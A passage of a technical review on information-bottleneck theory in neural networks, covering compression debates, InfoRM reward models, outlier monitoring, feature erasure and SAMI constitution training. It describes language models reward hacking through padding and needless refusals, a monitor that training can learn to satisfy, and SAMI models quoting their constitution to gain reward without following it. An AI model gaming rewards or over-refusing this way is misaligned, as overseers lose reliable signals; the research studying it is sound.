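Fixed bins suit tanh, whose range never changes, better than ReLU, whose outputs can grow without limit. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell therefore adjusted the bins or the assumed noise to the network's current outputs. They found compression in some networks without a saturating function such as tanh, although the amount varied widely with the random starting weights. Penalizing large weights increased compression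 and reduced overfitting, but only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization.

Adapting the bins to the outputs removes the effect of scale. In the ReLU example, bins that stretched with the outputs would give the correct 1.5 bits at every weight. But the network itself does not bin its outputs, so the estimate describes how the outputs are arranged, not what later layers could recover from them.

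Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, answered this objection by studying quantized networks, whose neurons can each produce only a limited number of values. A neuron stored with 8 bits, for example, has at most 256 possible outputs. If two inputs produce the same values across a layer, no later layer can tell them apart, so the rounding does lose information. Quantization also let Lorenzen and colleagues compute the mutual information exactly.

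Lorenzen and colleagues avoided measurement error by studying quantized networks, in which mutual information can be computed exactly. Compression also occurred in these networks, so they concluded that the early results were not just artifacts of binning. But in the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, compression depended on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had found. The two phases, fitting and compression, are therefore not universal.

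The method is also of little use for studying wide layers. Twenty neurons with 8-bit outputs have 2¹⁶⁰ possible output combinations. In a dataset of 60,000 pictures, nearly every picture could produce a different combination, and the computed information would stay near log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, throughout training.

A different reply came from theory. Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved that compression can limit the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and on its training data. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit grows with

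√[ (I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n ]

where the encoder is the part of the network that computes T. The first term counts what T keeps about the input beyond its label. The second measures how much the encoder itself depends on the training examples, which excludes the lookup table described earlier: its output holds little information, but the table has stored every training label.

The theorem supports a weaker claim than the original one. If both terms are small, the gap is small, but a network with large terms may still generalize well for some other reason. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling this information is one way to control the error, but not a necessary one. The infinite-information problem also affects the theorem. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the first term is usually infinite, so the theorem gives a useful limit only when real noise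 or rounding keeps the information finite.

Their experiments give the link some support. They trained networks on small color photographs while varying settings such as batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues reprint rank correlations with the generalization gap, measured in loss, of 0.70 for the lowest value of I(X;T|Y) among the layers and 0.84 after adding the term for the training set. Networks with less information therefore tended to have smaller gaps. But the estimates came from an adaptive method that assumes noise, so the old objection applies to them. Settings such as weight decay could also have reduced both the estimated information and the gap, without one causing the other.

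### Recent work

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the original compression term with one based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination, just as knowing whether two coin tosses match requires seeing both. With the new term, compression phases also appear in ReLU networks. This may describe learning better, but it doesn't support the original claim, because the new term can fall without a fall in I(X;T).

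Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models whose developers had saved copies throughout training. Ordinary bins would need far too much memory at this scale, so they used a softer form of binning. For each token (a word or part of a word), they took the model's internal representation, kept only its direction, and compared it with 100 randomly chosen directions. They then divided each representation among the 100, giving closer directions a larger share. They used the entropy of the resulting distribution, averaged over the layers, as a proxy for the entropy of T.

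They estimate I(X;T) by measuring how much the entropy of T falls once the current token, or a short sequence ending in it, is known. They estimate I(T;Y) the same way, using the tokens that follow. In OLMo2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, both quantities rose early in training, and then I(X;T) fell as the model's prediction error leveled off. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. In the 1-billion-parameter version, both quantities also rose at first, but the model then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the predicted optimum.

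Size alone does not explain the difference. In the Pythia family, the model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had seen too little text. Both Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since one can always call a model that hasn't compressed too small or undertrained.

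The old objection still applies in a milder form. Keeping only directions prevents growing weights from creating a false phase, and the pattern held with 50 reference directions and on three sets of text. But the model has no such reference directions, and later layers can use differences too fine for 100 of them to register. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they are not estimating the true entropy and propose their figures for comparisons between models. (They also describe the 2017 experiment as using handwritten digits, but its information-plane results came from the 12-digit patterns.)

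Conklin and colleagues' claim that models approach "optimal" compression needs more caution. They measure it by the ratio I(T;Y) / I(X;T), which can't exceed 1 for the true quantities when the output depends on T only through X. They admit that the real bottleneck limit may be lower. The estimates come closer to 1 for longer sequences, but rare sequences move them toward 1 regardless of learning. If every sequence occurred only once in the sample, the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would average the same numbers, and the ratio would be 1 for any model. Some of the estimates for four-token sequences appear to cross the limit, which they attribute partly to sparse data.

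Across 47 models, the ratio for single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, but only 0.07 with how well the models followed precise instructions. A designer who wants a model to follow instructions would therefore learn little from this measure, even if it tracks general ability.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether irrelevant information disappears. They showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the picture from the model's internal state or its logits, the scores it gives each possible next token.

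For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe of the internal state could tell whether a photograph contained a person 94% of the time, although the question had been about something else. A probe given only the output scores for "yes" and "no" did no better than chance, at 50%. With several hundred of the highest scores, it was right 92% of the time, so the output scores still contained the irrelevant fact.

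Fedzechkina and colleagues did not estimate mutual information, and the infinite-information problem does not affect their result. Whether a photograph contains a person is a yes-or-no fact with at most 1 bit of entropy. If half the photographs contain one, a probe accuracy of 94% implies at least 0.67 bits of mutual information. A failed probe would prove less, because a more powerful one might succeed. Even a successful probe does not show that the model used the fact in its answer.

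Both results can be correct. Comparing a model against a hundred reference directions is a coarse measurement, so the model can appear compressed even when a probe still finds small details. Such details are also useful to a general-purpose model, since the next question may be about the person. The bottleneck theory defines irrelevant information relative to a fixed target Y, and these models don't have one.

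Yang, Shi and colleagues use a network's predictions, not its representations, to estimate how many bits it would take to describe the trained network. They split the training data into 40 blocks, train on the first, measure the network's loss on the labels of the second, add that block to the training data, and so on. They add up these losses, subtract the final network's loss on the full training set, and call the result the prequential regret. They prove that, under a condition they can't check directly, its average is at least as large as the description length of the network's weights.

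The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. Computing it requires no binning or high-dimensional estimation, because it uses only the probabilities that the network gives to labels. But each block of data is new to the network that predicts it, so the regret compares losses on unseen data with losses on training data, which is nearly the definition of the generalization gap. The high correlation is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence that a shorter description causes better generalization.

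Their accompanying guarantee for deterministic training cannot fill this gap, because as stated it allows an error rate of 100% on the test set, however small the regret is. To cover every way of splitting the examples into training and test sets, the guarantee divides its probability threshold by the number of possible splits. The chance that a random split leaves every test example wrong is at least one divided by that number, so the guarantee cannot rule out that outcome.

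### What the dispute leaves open for penalties

Researchers have established that the two phases are not universal, because whether hidden layers compress depends on the activation function, even when mutual information is computed exactly. They have also shown that networks can generalize without measured compression and can compress without generalizing well. In an ordinary deterministic network with continuous inputs, any finite estimate of I(X;T) depends on the bins or noise the researcher assumes. Researchers do not yet know whether the clustering that such estimates detect helps networks generalize, or why it appears in some language models and not in others.

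The dispute was about whether ordinary training compresses by itself, so it doesn't settle whether adding a bottleneck penalty, which forces compression, works. Designers who use the variational bottleneck, a common form of the penalty that some apply to reward models, add real noise to T. The information is then normally finite, and a reference distribution gives an upper bound that training can safely minimize. Saxe and colleagues explicitly left open the use of such methods in noisy or quantized networks.

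Some of the objections do carry over. When each input has one correct label, a small change in β may switch the solution from keeping all the information about the label to keeping none. A penalty on T alone does not stop the encoder from memorizing its training set. A lower information total does not show that the unwanted feature was removed, so a designer has to test for that feature separately and check the model's behavior on new data.

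## Penalties that limit what a model uses

A network that ignores irrelevant details of its input should depend less on accidental patterns in its training data. The variational information bottleneck aims for this by adding noise to a representation and penalizing the information that gets through. In experiments with reward models, it has reduced reward hacking by the language models trained on them, but the experiments do not show that it removed the irrelevant information.

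### The variational bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, turned the bottleneck objective into a loss that ordinary training can minimize. For each input x, their encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every coordinate of the representation, which is then

z = μ(x) + σ(x) × ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. A second network, the decoder, predicts the label y from z.

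Minimizing the decoder's prediction loss raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y), because the data fix H(Y). To limit I(Z;X), Alemi and colleagues penalize the average KL divergence from p(z|x) to a fixed reference distribution r(z), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. As with any fixed reference, this divergence can exceed the true information but never fall below it. The complete loss is

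average of −log q(y|z) + β × average of KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

A larger β means more compression here, whereas in Tishby's original formula it means less.

For each coordinate, the penalty works out to

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. It therefore pulls the means toward zero and rewards noise until σ reaches 1. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means follow a Gaussian with variance 0.99 across inputs. The coordinate as a whole then matches the reference, and the average penalty of 2.30 nats is exactly its information about the input. But if the encoder gave every input a mean of 2 and a σ of 1, the coordinate would hold no information and the penalty would still be 2 nats. So the penalty discourages large or precise values whether or not they carry information, and it may help a network for that reason alone.

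On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. Other researchers had reached 1.17% with the same architecture by penalizing overconfident predictions, so the advantage was small. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. At the best settings the penalty was roughly 10 to 100 bits. This is an upper bound, so the representation may have held less information, but it could still have held much more than the digit's identity.

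The loss does not specify which details to drop. Alemi and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that require the user to name the sensitive parts of the input. However, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data counts as relevant, so the encoder will keep it if the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty.

### InfoRM

Developers train a reward model on human rankings to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. In reward hacking, the language model learns to raise its score through features such as padding or needless refusals, and the quality of its responses falls while the score keeps rising.

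Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational bottleneck inside the reward model. They replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs means and standard deviations for a code of up to 128 numbers. A small network turns a noisy sample of the code into a score r. If people preferred response w to response l, the loss is

−log s(r_w − r_l) + β (KL_w + KL_l)

where s is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores into a probability that w is the preferred response, and each KL term is the penalty on one response's code.

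Their stated aim is to penalize I(X;S|Y), the information that the code S keeps about the responses X beyond the ranking Y. The loss penalizes all of I(X;S) instead. The code depends on the ranking only through the responses, so I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y), and the objective becomes

(1 − β) I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

At β = 0.1, the best setting found, this substitution does little harm because it lowers the weight on useful information by only a tenth.

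The penalty is strict at that setting. A code of pure noise would incur no penalty, and its prediction loss would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because predictions would be no better than chance. If training achieves a total loss no higher than this, the average penalty can be at most 6.9 nats per pair, or about 3.5 nats per response. This limit applies to the training data, not to responses that a language model later generates.

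In their first experiments, Miao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to rank pairs of responses. In one version, they flipped 25% of the rankings to imitate disagreement among people. They trained smaller reward models on the rankings, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against each. With a standard reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when some rankings were flipped.

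They then trained reward models on Anthropic's real human rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting language models. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM version won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard version and lost 12.0%. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5% against a standard reward model with this penalty, and won 43.1% and lost 23.8% against an ensemble of reward models.

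A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, covers four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described.) It reports nearly the same figures as above for a mix of two helpfulness prompts to one harmlessness prompt, which it describes as having a low risk of hacking. With equal numbers of each, InfoRM still won 62% to 71% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts against the standard model with a KL penalty, but on harmlessness prompts it lost more often than it won with two of the four models.

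### Outliers as a warning sign

The remedy in the 2025 paper builds on a pattern that Miao and colleagues noticed in 2024. They asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In InfoRM's code, most of the hacked responses lay far from the responses that the language model had given before reinforcement learning. This is probably because training keeps codes near zero only for responses like those in the ranked data, so the codes for unusual new responses can take any value.

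Their first measure of this, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the new responses into clusters and adds up the distance from each cluster to the nearest old response, weighted by the cluster's size. In one run with a standard reward model, it jumped between training steps 600 and 700, as the outliers appeared. In 2025 they switched to the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √[ (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m) ]

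Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the old responses' codes. The formula measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. If two coordinates vary independently, a shift of 1 counts as 10 along one that usually varies by 0.1 and as 0.5 along one that usually varies by 2.

Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) penalizes this distance, D, during reinforcement learning. The language model is trained on r − γD, where r is the reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of new responses whose distance exceeds a cutoff, set so that 99% of old responses would fall within it if their codes were Gaussian. With a code of 128 numbers, a typical old response has a distance of about 11.3, and the cutoff is about 13.0.

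Before applying MOP's 1% threshold, Miao and colleagues discard old responses outside a high-probability region and pass the codes through an extra mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more. The threshold therefore should not be read as a false-alarm rate.

The table shows GPT-4's judgments on harmlessness prompts, always compared against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

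| Language model | InfoRM alone: won / lost | InfoRM with IBL: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

On the prompts where hacking was most common, the bottleneck alone was no more reliable than the ordinary safeguard, and much of the improvement came from keeping the language model near its old responses. IBL restricts the model less than a KL penalty does, because it allows any wording whose code looks normal. When Miao and colleagues combined InfoRM with each safeguard, IBL was clearly better on helpfulness prompts and slightly better on harmlessness prompts.

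They also prove that IBL is equivalent to scoring each response by the worst reward model consistent with the data. The proof assumes that the score is a linear function of the code and that the ranked responses came from the starting language model. Neither assumption holds exactly in their experiments, where the score comes from a multilayer network and the rankings from Anthropic's dataset.

MOP stayed low throughout training with IBL, but that is weak evidence of success, since IBL trains the language model to reduce the distance that MOP is based on. A test of early stopping is more convincing because training did not reward the language model for making its codes look normal. Miao and colleagues trained a language model against a standard reward model, used InfoRM only to monitor it, and stopped when MOP indicated a problem. GPT-4 rated the result above that of training against the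 standard reward model with a KL penalty.

### Whether irrelevant information was removed

Both papers cite shorter answers as evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information. People often prefer detailed answers, so a reward model can learn to favor length itself. Language models trained against InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. But answer length measures the language model's behavior, not the contents of the code. A reward model that was harder to exploit for some other reason could also lead to shorter answers.

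The objective gives little reason to expect the code to drop length. If the longer response wins 65% of the time, knowing which one is longer provides 0.07 bits about the ranking, and the loss rewards the code for keeping that information. The loss would favor dropping length only if other features, such as the amount of relevant detail, already predicted the ranking about as well. The limit of 3.5 nats doesn't force length out either, because encoding whether a response is longer than the median takes at most 0.69 nats.

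Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that less information in the code means a smaller gap between the errors on training data and new data. As printed, it takes the square root of the logarithm of I(X;S), which is not a real number when I(X;S) is below 1. Even a corrected version would cover only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, but reinforcement learning searches for responses unlike the training data.

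Accuracy on unfamiliar rankings is better evidence, because it involves neither GPT-4's opinion nor reinforcement learning. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM and the standard reward model were equally accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness rankings, at about 74%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the standard model 40.6%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the scores were 68.7% and 64.9%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains on these two tests were smaller, at 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points. This pattern is what one would expect if InfoRM relied less on quirks of its training data, but many other forms of regularization also help with unfamiliar data.

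The strength of the penalty, β, matters. With β below 0.1, MOP rose sharply late in training, and GPT-4's ratings were also best at 0.1. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from the extra layers. But changing β changes the noise, the size of the code and the amount of information at once.

An ablation could separate these effects. If σ is fixed at 1, the penalty on each coordinate reduces to ½μ². One version could keep this term but remove the noise, which leaves an ordinary penalty on large values and puts no finite limit on the information in a continuous code. If that reward model resisted hacking as well as InfoRM does, limiting information would not explain the resistance. Another version could keep the noise, drop the penalty, and hold the length of the mean vector constant so that the encoder could not overwhelm the noise by scaling up its outputs. All versions should have the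 same ranking accuracy and a similar spread of scores, since smaller scores could weaken reinforcement learning on their own.

None of this would show whether the code still contains information about length. To find out, a researcher could train a classifier to predict length from the code, using responses that people rated equally good, and repeat the test on a standard reward model. The researcher could then pad responses without adding content and measure how the scores change, to see whether each reward model uses the information the classifier finds. If InfoRM reduced hacking but both results matched the standard model's, it would be more robust without having removed the information about length.

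In image classification, concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people can read, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts. They often "leak": the concept scores also carry other information about the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on I(X;C), the information between the image and the concept scores, and found reduced leakage without the expected compression. On bird photographs, one measure of leakage fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for a common type of model, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to just under 73%.

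But by Galliamov and colleagues' estimates, the basic models without the penalty had compressed the image more than the penalized ones. They suggest that the basic models had discarded useful information too. Varying β from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed accuracy. One of their two variants reduced leakage just as much as the other, even though it rewards larger noise in the concept scores instead of estimating I(X;C). The penalty seems to have helped, but probably not by lowering I(X;C) as intended.

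### Removing a named feature

A small enough average KL term would protect against every classifier. If it were 0.01 nats, no feature of the input could share more than 0.01 nats with the representation, but the representation would also be almost useless for its main task. A designer who wants to remove one feature A, such as an author's gender, needs a term that targets I(Z;A).

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* builds such a term from the same parts. The representation depends on A only through the input, so

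I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A)

The KL penalty is an upper bound on I(Z;X), and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and A gives a lower bound on I(Z;X|A). Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives an upper bound on I(Z;A), which training can safely minimize. Because the decoder receives A directly, storing A in Z does not improve the reconstruction. However, the bound on I(Z;A) includes the unknown constant H(X|A), so a designer can lower it without knowing how close to zero it is.

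Adversarial removal is the more popular method. A classifier, the adversary, learns to predict A from the representation Z, and the encoder learns to make the adversary fail while still doing its main task. This only minimizes a lower bound on I(Z;A), and the bound can reach zero while Z still contains information about A.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the signs match for women and differ for men. An adversary that can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates gets its lowest log loss by answering 50% every time. But multiplying the coordinates reveals the gender, so the representation holds one full bit of information about it. Neural adversaries can learn to multiply the coordinates, but the encoder only has to raise the current adversary's loss, and it can do so by encoding gender differently instead of removing it.

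In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against adversaries trained to recover the writers' demographic attributes. During training, the adversaries' accuracy on held-out data fell to chance, but new classifiers trained afterward on the finished representations recovered the attributes at rates above chance. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that designers should not rely on adversarial training to make a representation independent of a sensitive feature.

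A serious leak is possible even when a classifier's accuracy is modest. For a feature with two equally common values, 60% accuracy shows only that the mutual information is at least 0.03 bits. But accuracy would also be 60% if one text in five fully revealed the author's gender and the others revealed nothing. A fifth of the authors would then have no protection, and the true mutual information would be 0.2 bits.

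Linear erasure gives an exact guarantee against linear classifiers, but not against all classifiers. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts representations so that their average is the same for every value of the feature, with the smallest possible change in squared distance. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so its average is also the same for every value of the feature. Because the log loss is a convex function of the score, replacing the varying scores for each value with their average cannot increase the average loss. A constant prediction therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

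The guarantee covers log loss and other convex losses, but not accuracy. In the example of matching signs, men and women already have the same average representation, so LEACE would change nothing. A straight line can still classify 75% of people correctly by separating one of the four sign combinations from the rest, and a nonlinear classifier can classify everyone correctly.

Whether a model can still use an erased feature depends on what comes after the representation it was erased from. If the rest of the system is a single linear classifier trained with log loss, training gives it no reason to use the feature. In a language model, the later layers are nonlinear and could recover it. A designer who erases a feature there should train a strong new classifier to predict the feature from the later layers' output, and check whether changing the feature in the input still changes the model's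 answers.

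## Training a model to follow written principles

If a model follows written principles, its responses depend on them, so some researchers train for that dependence directly. The main method, SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information) by Fränken and colleagues, trains a model to increase I(Y;C|X), the mutual information between a response Y and a constitution C (a set of written principles) given the query X. In their tests, SAMI usually made models follow the principles more closely, as judged by GPT-4. But a response gets the full reward if it reveals which constitution the model was given, and a model can do that by quoting the constitution.

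### How SAMI works

SAMI uses no human ratings and no example responses. One round goes as follows:

1. A language model writes several principles, each with its opposite. Choosing one version of each principle gives a constitution, so two principles give four possible constitutions.
2. For each query, the algorithm draws two constitutions, and the model writes a response under each.
3. The model calculates the log-probability of each response under each constitution, which gives a table with two rows and two columns.
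4. The loss turns the table into two matching tasks: picking the constitution that produced a given response, and picking the response that a given constitution produced. Cross-entropy penalizes a low probability for the right match.
5. After a few updates, the new model writes the responses for the next round, which trains a fresh copy of the original model on them.

Here is an invented example, with log-probabilities in nats.

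| Response | Under "be brief" | Under "be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary, written under "be brief" | −40 | −43 |
| Long summary, written under "be lengthy" | −95 | −90 |

In the first task, each response is more probable under its own constitution, and the correct matches get probabilities of 95% and 99%. In the second task, the short summary is far more probable than the long one even under "be lengthy", because long texts have lower total probabilities.

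### The bound and the added assumption

SAMI uses InfoNCE with the model's own probabilities π(y|x,c) as the critic. For one query x, the bound is as follows, and its average over queries is a bound on I(Y;C|X):

I(Y;C|X=x) ≥ average of log [ π(y|x,c) / ( (1/K) Σₖ π(y|x,cₖ) ) ]

Here c is the constitution that produced y, and the sum covers all K constitutions drawn, including c. This is the first matching task.

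The second task compares responses for one constitution. Its ideal critic is π(y|x,c) / P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the response's average probability over all constitutions. P(y|x) cancels in the first task because it is the same for every candidate, but in the second task it can differ between candidates. Fränken and colleagues remove it by assuming that all the sampled responses have the same P(y|x).

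In the example, the two values are about e⁻⁴¹ and e⁻⁹¹, so the assumption fails badly. The table can be used to correct this, because the average of a row's probabilities estimates P(y|x). Dividing by this estimate raises the right matches in the second task to 99% and 95%. Fränken and colleagues mention normalizing by average response length, which could shrink the gap, and they blame this normalization for SAMI's tendency to produce longer responses.

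Without the assumption, the second formula is still a lower bound as long as the candidates are independent, because InfoNCE then holds for any critic. Suppose a model follows each of two opposite constitutions 90% of the time, so that the true mutual information is 0.37 nats. If the algorithm always compares one response from each constitution, the candidates are not independent. The first formula still gives 0.37, but the second gives 0.46, because a response from the opposite constitution is easier to rule out than a random one. The experiment with the largest model used deliberately contrasting constitutions, so its objective may not have been a lower bound.

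### What training changed

In the first experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained the pretrained model Mistral 7B on principles of helpfulness and harmlessness written by Claude Opus. To compare the trained model with the original, they showed GPT-4 the principles the models were meant to follow and one response from each model, in random order, and asked which response fitted the principles better. After three rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response on 66% of 250 helpfulness queries and 77% of 250 harmlessness queries.

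These figures include a correction for length, because GPT-4 tends to favor longer responses and SAMI's responses had become longer. Fränken and colleagues calculated one win rate for queries where SAMI's response was longer than the original model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two. Suppose SAMI's response was longer on 200 of 250 queries, and SAMI won 80% of those but only 52% of the other 50. The raw win rate would be 74% and the corrected one 66%. The correction does not account for how much longer a response is.

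SAMI won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness against Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had trained to follow instructions. With 250 queries the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 54% could easily be chance. Fränken and colleagues conclude that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning.

They also trained models to write summaries that were both concise and comprehensive. With principles written by Mistral 7B Instruct, the trained Mistral 7B beat its original version 71% of the time, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B beat its own 63% of the time. Against Mistral 7B Instruct, the trained models won 47% and 65% of the time, respectively. Principles from Claude Opus gave similar results. The original models were sometimes weak opponents. One published summary from the original Mistral 7B repeats the same sentence until it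 is cut off, so some of the wins may be due more to coherent writing than to following the principles.

A third experiment used Llama 3 70B and twenty styles of summary, such as pirate speech and scientific language, each with its opposite. Fränken and colleagues trained the model on fifteen styles and held out five: satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic. The trained model beat the original 60% of the time on the training styles and 63% on the held-out styles. When it reasoned about the principles before writing, it won 68% and 67% of the time. The skill therefore carried over to new styles of summary, though this doesn't show that it would extend to moral principles or other tasks.

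The final Mistral model received only six gradient updates, each on 128 examples, and the final Llama model received twelve. Fränken and colleagues kept the number small to avoid "gibberish", and a penalty for drifting from the original model did not help in their early tests. The results therefore give little evidence about whether further optimization would keep improving behavior.

### How much information the responses carried

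Training compares two constitutions per query, so InfoNCE cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Yet Fränken and colleagues report values of 1.27 for helpfulness queries and 1.91 for harmlessness queries before any training. They refer to all four constitutions for this evaluation, which would raise the ceiling to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but 1.91 is still too high. Both values would be possible if they were in bits, where the ceiling for four constitutions is 2, but the published loss code uses natural logarithms and the paper doesn't state a unit. It is unclear how they calculated these values.

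A model's mutual information before training was a poor guide to how much it could improve. If the values are in bits, the untrained model was already at 96% of the maximum on harmlessness queries, yet the trained model won 77% of comparisons against it. On summaries, the untrained Mistral started at only 0.10, and training produced a similar win rate.

### Revealing a constitution without following it

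One principle in the first experiment is that the model's responses should be "detailed and insightful". When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model introduces "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe is no more detailed than the original model's. When asked for pranks with a pen, it begins "As per the constitution" and lists five ideas, but the fifth repeats the first. It declines to give an actor's email address because this is "not within the scope of my constitution".

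The objective rewards such phrases heavily. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 50% under one constitution and 0.1% under its opposite, and the rest of the response fits both equally well. The phrase alone then identifies the constitution with odds of 500 to 1, and the response receives a reward of 0.691 nats out of a possible 0.693 on the first task, so better conduct can add almost nothing.

Training changed the substance of some responses. After training, the model recommended a locksmith instead of explaining how to pick a lock, and it answered a harmless request for pranks that it had previously refused. But GPT-4 saw the constitution while judging, so responses that echoed the constitution's wording may have seemed to follow it more closely than they did. A fairer test would remove the echoed wording before judging or use a judge that hasn't seen the constitution.

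*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) tried the second approach, training Llama 3.1 8B on responses from its instruction-tuned version. It compared SAMI with plain fine-tuning on the good responses and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When GPT-4 judged responses by the principles, SAMI won 58% of comparisons with plain fine-tuning and 57.5% with DPO. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing the principles, the three methods were about even, with win rates of 49% to 51%.

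The tie doesn't prove that SAMI only added echoes, since a response can follow a style principle without being better overall. Govande also trained Mistral 7B on grade-school math problems, where answers are either right or wrong, with "think step by step" as one of the principles. SAMI raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for plain fine-tuning. He suggests that SAMI gave equal weight to this principle and a much less useful one about formatting.

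### Where the direction comes from

Mutual information would be the same if the model violated every principle it now follows and followed every one it now violates, so SAMI relies on the original model's tendency to do roughly what a prompt asks, and strengthens it. If a model reacts the wrong way to some principle, for example by mentioning a topic more often when told to avoid it, SAMI could strengthen that mistake.

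Fränken and colleagues also guided the model by hand in modest ways. They shortened the helpfulness and harmlessness principles, and removed training responses that began with "I'm sorry" to keep the model from learning to be evasive. Their summarization prompt included an example in which a user thanks the model for following the principles. These choices reflect human judgments about good behavior that the mutual information objective did not provide.

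SAMI also doesn't teach a model which principles to prefer. Two of the four dialogue constitutions contain instructions to disregard ethics and the law, and the loss rewards obeying these as much as obeying the harmless ones, so the trained model follows whichever constitution is in its prompt. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that this could help people train models to follow harmful principles, and they withheld the dialogue responses for that reason.

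### ENIGMA

*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) added a SAMI-style loss to reinforcement learning. The training rewarded Gemma 3 1B for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format and, to a lesser extent, for writing responses that made the principle in the prompt easy to identify, but not for answering correctly. Another term limited how far the model's internal representations could move.

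The effect of the principles was measured by how well the trained model's probabilities could pick the true principle from three candidates. The score cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The table compares two sets of principles with a control that replaced the information reward with random noise and dropped the other added terms. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

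| Training | Information score, nats | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Random noise | 0.008 | 33.9% | 18.3% |
| Original principles | 0.102 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| Rewritten principles | 0.094 | 50.2% | 20.5% |

The two sets of principles gave nearly the same information score, but one run gained 12 points on TruthfulQA and the other lost 14. Seneque and colleagues conclude that the content of the principles matters more than the amount of information. They propose a "Sufficiency Index" for choosing principles before training, and the rewritten set scored higher on it.

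Two runs are too few to support that index, and these two may have had the same objective. Both sets use the same positive principles, from the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, and differ only in the negative ones. According to the description of training, both the principle in each prompt and the wrong candidates come from the positive set. If that description is complete, chance or some unreported difference caused the 26-point gap.

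The scores are also very low. A score of 0.094 nats corresponds to giving the true principle a probability of about 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Seneque and colleagues describe the score as a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate of mutual information.

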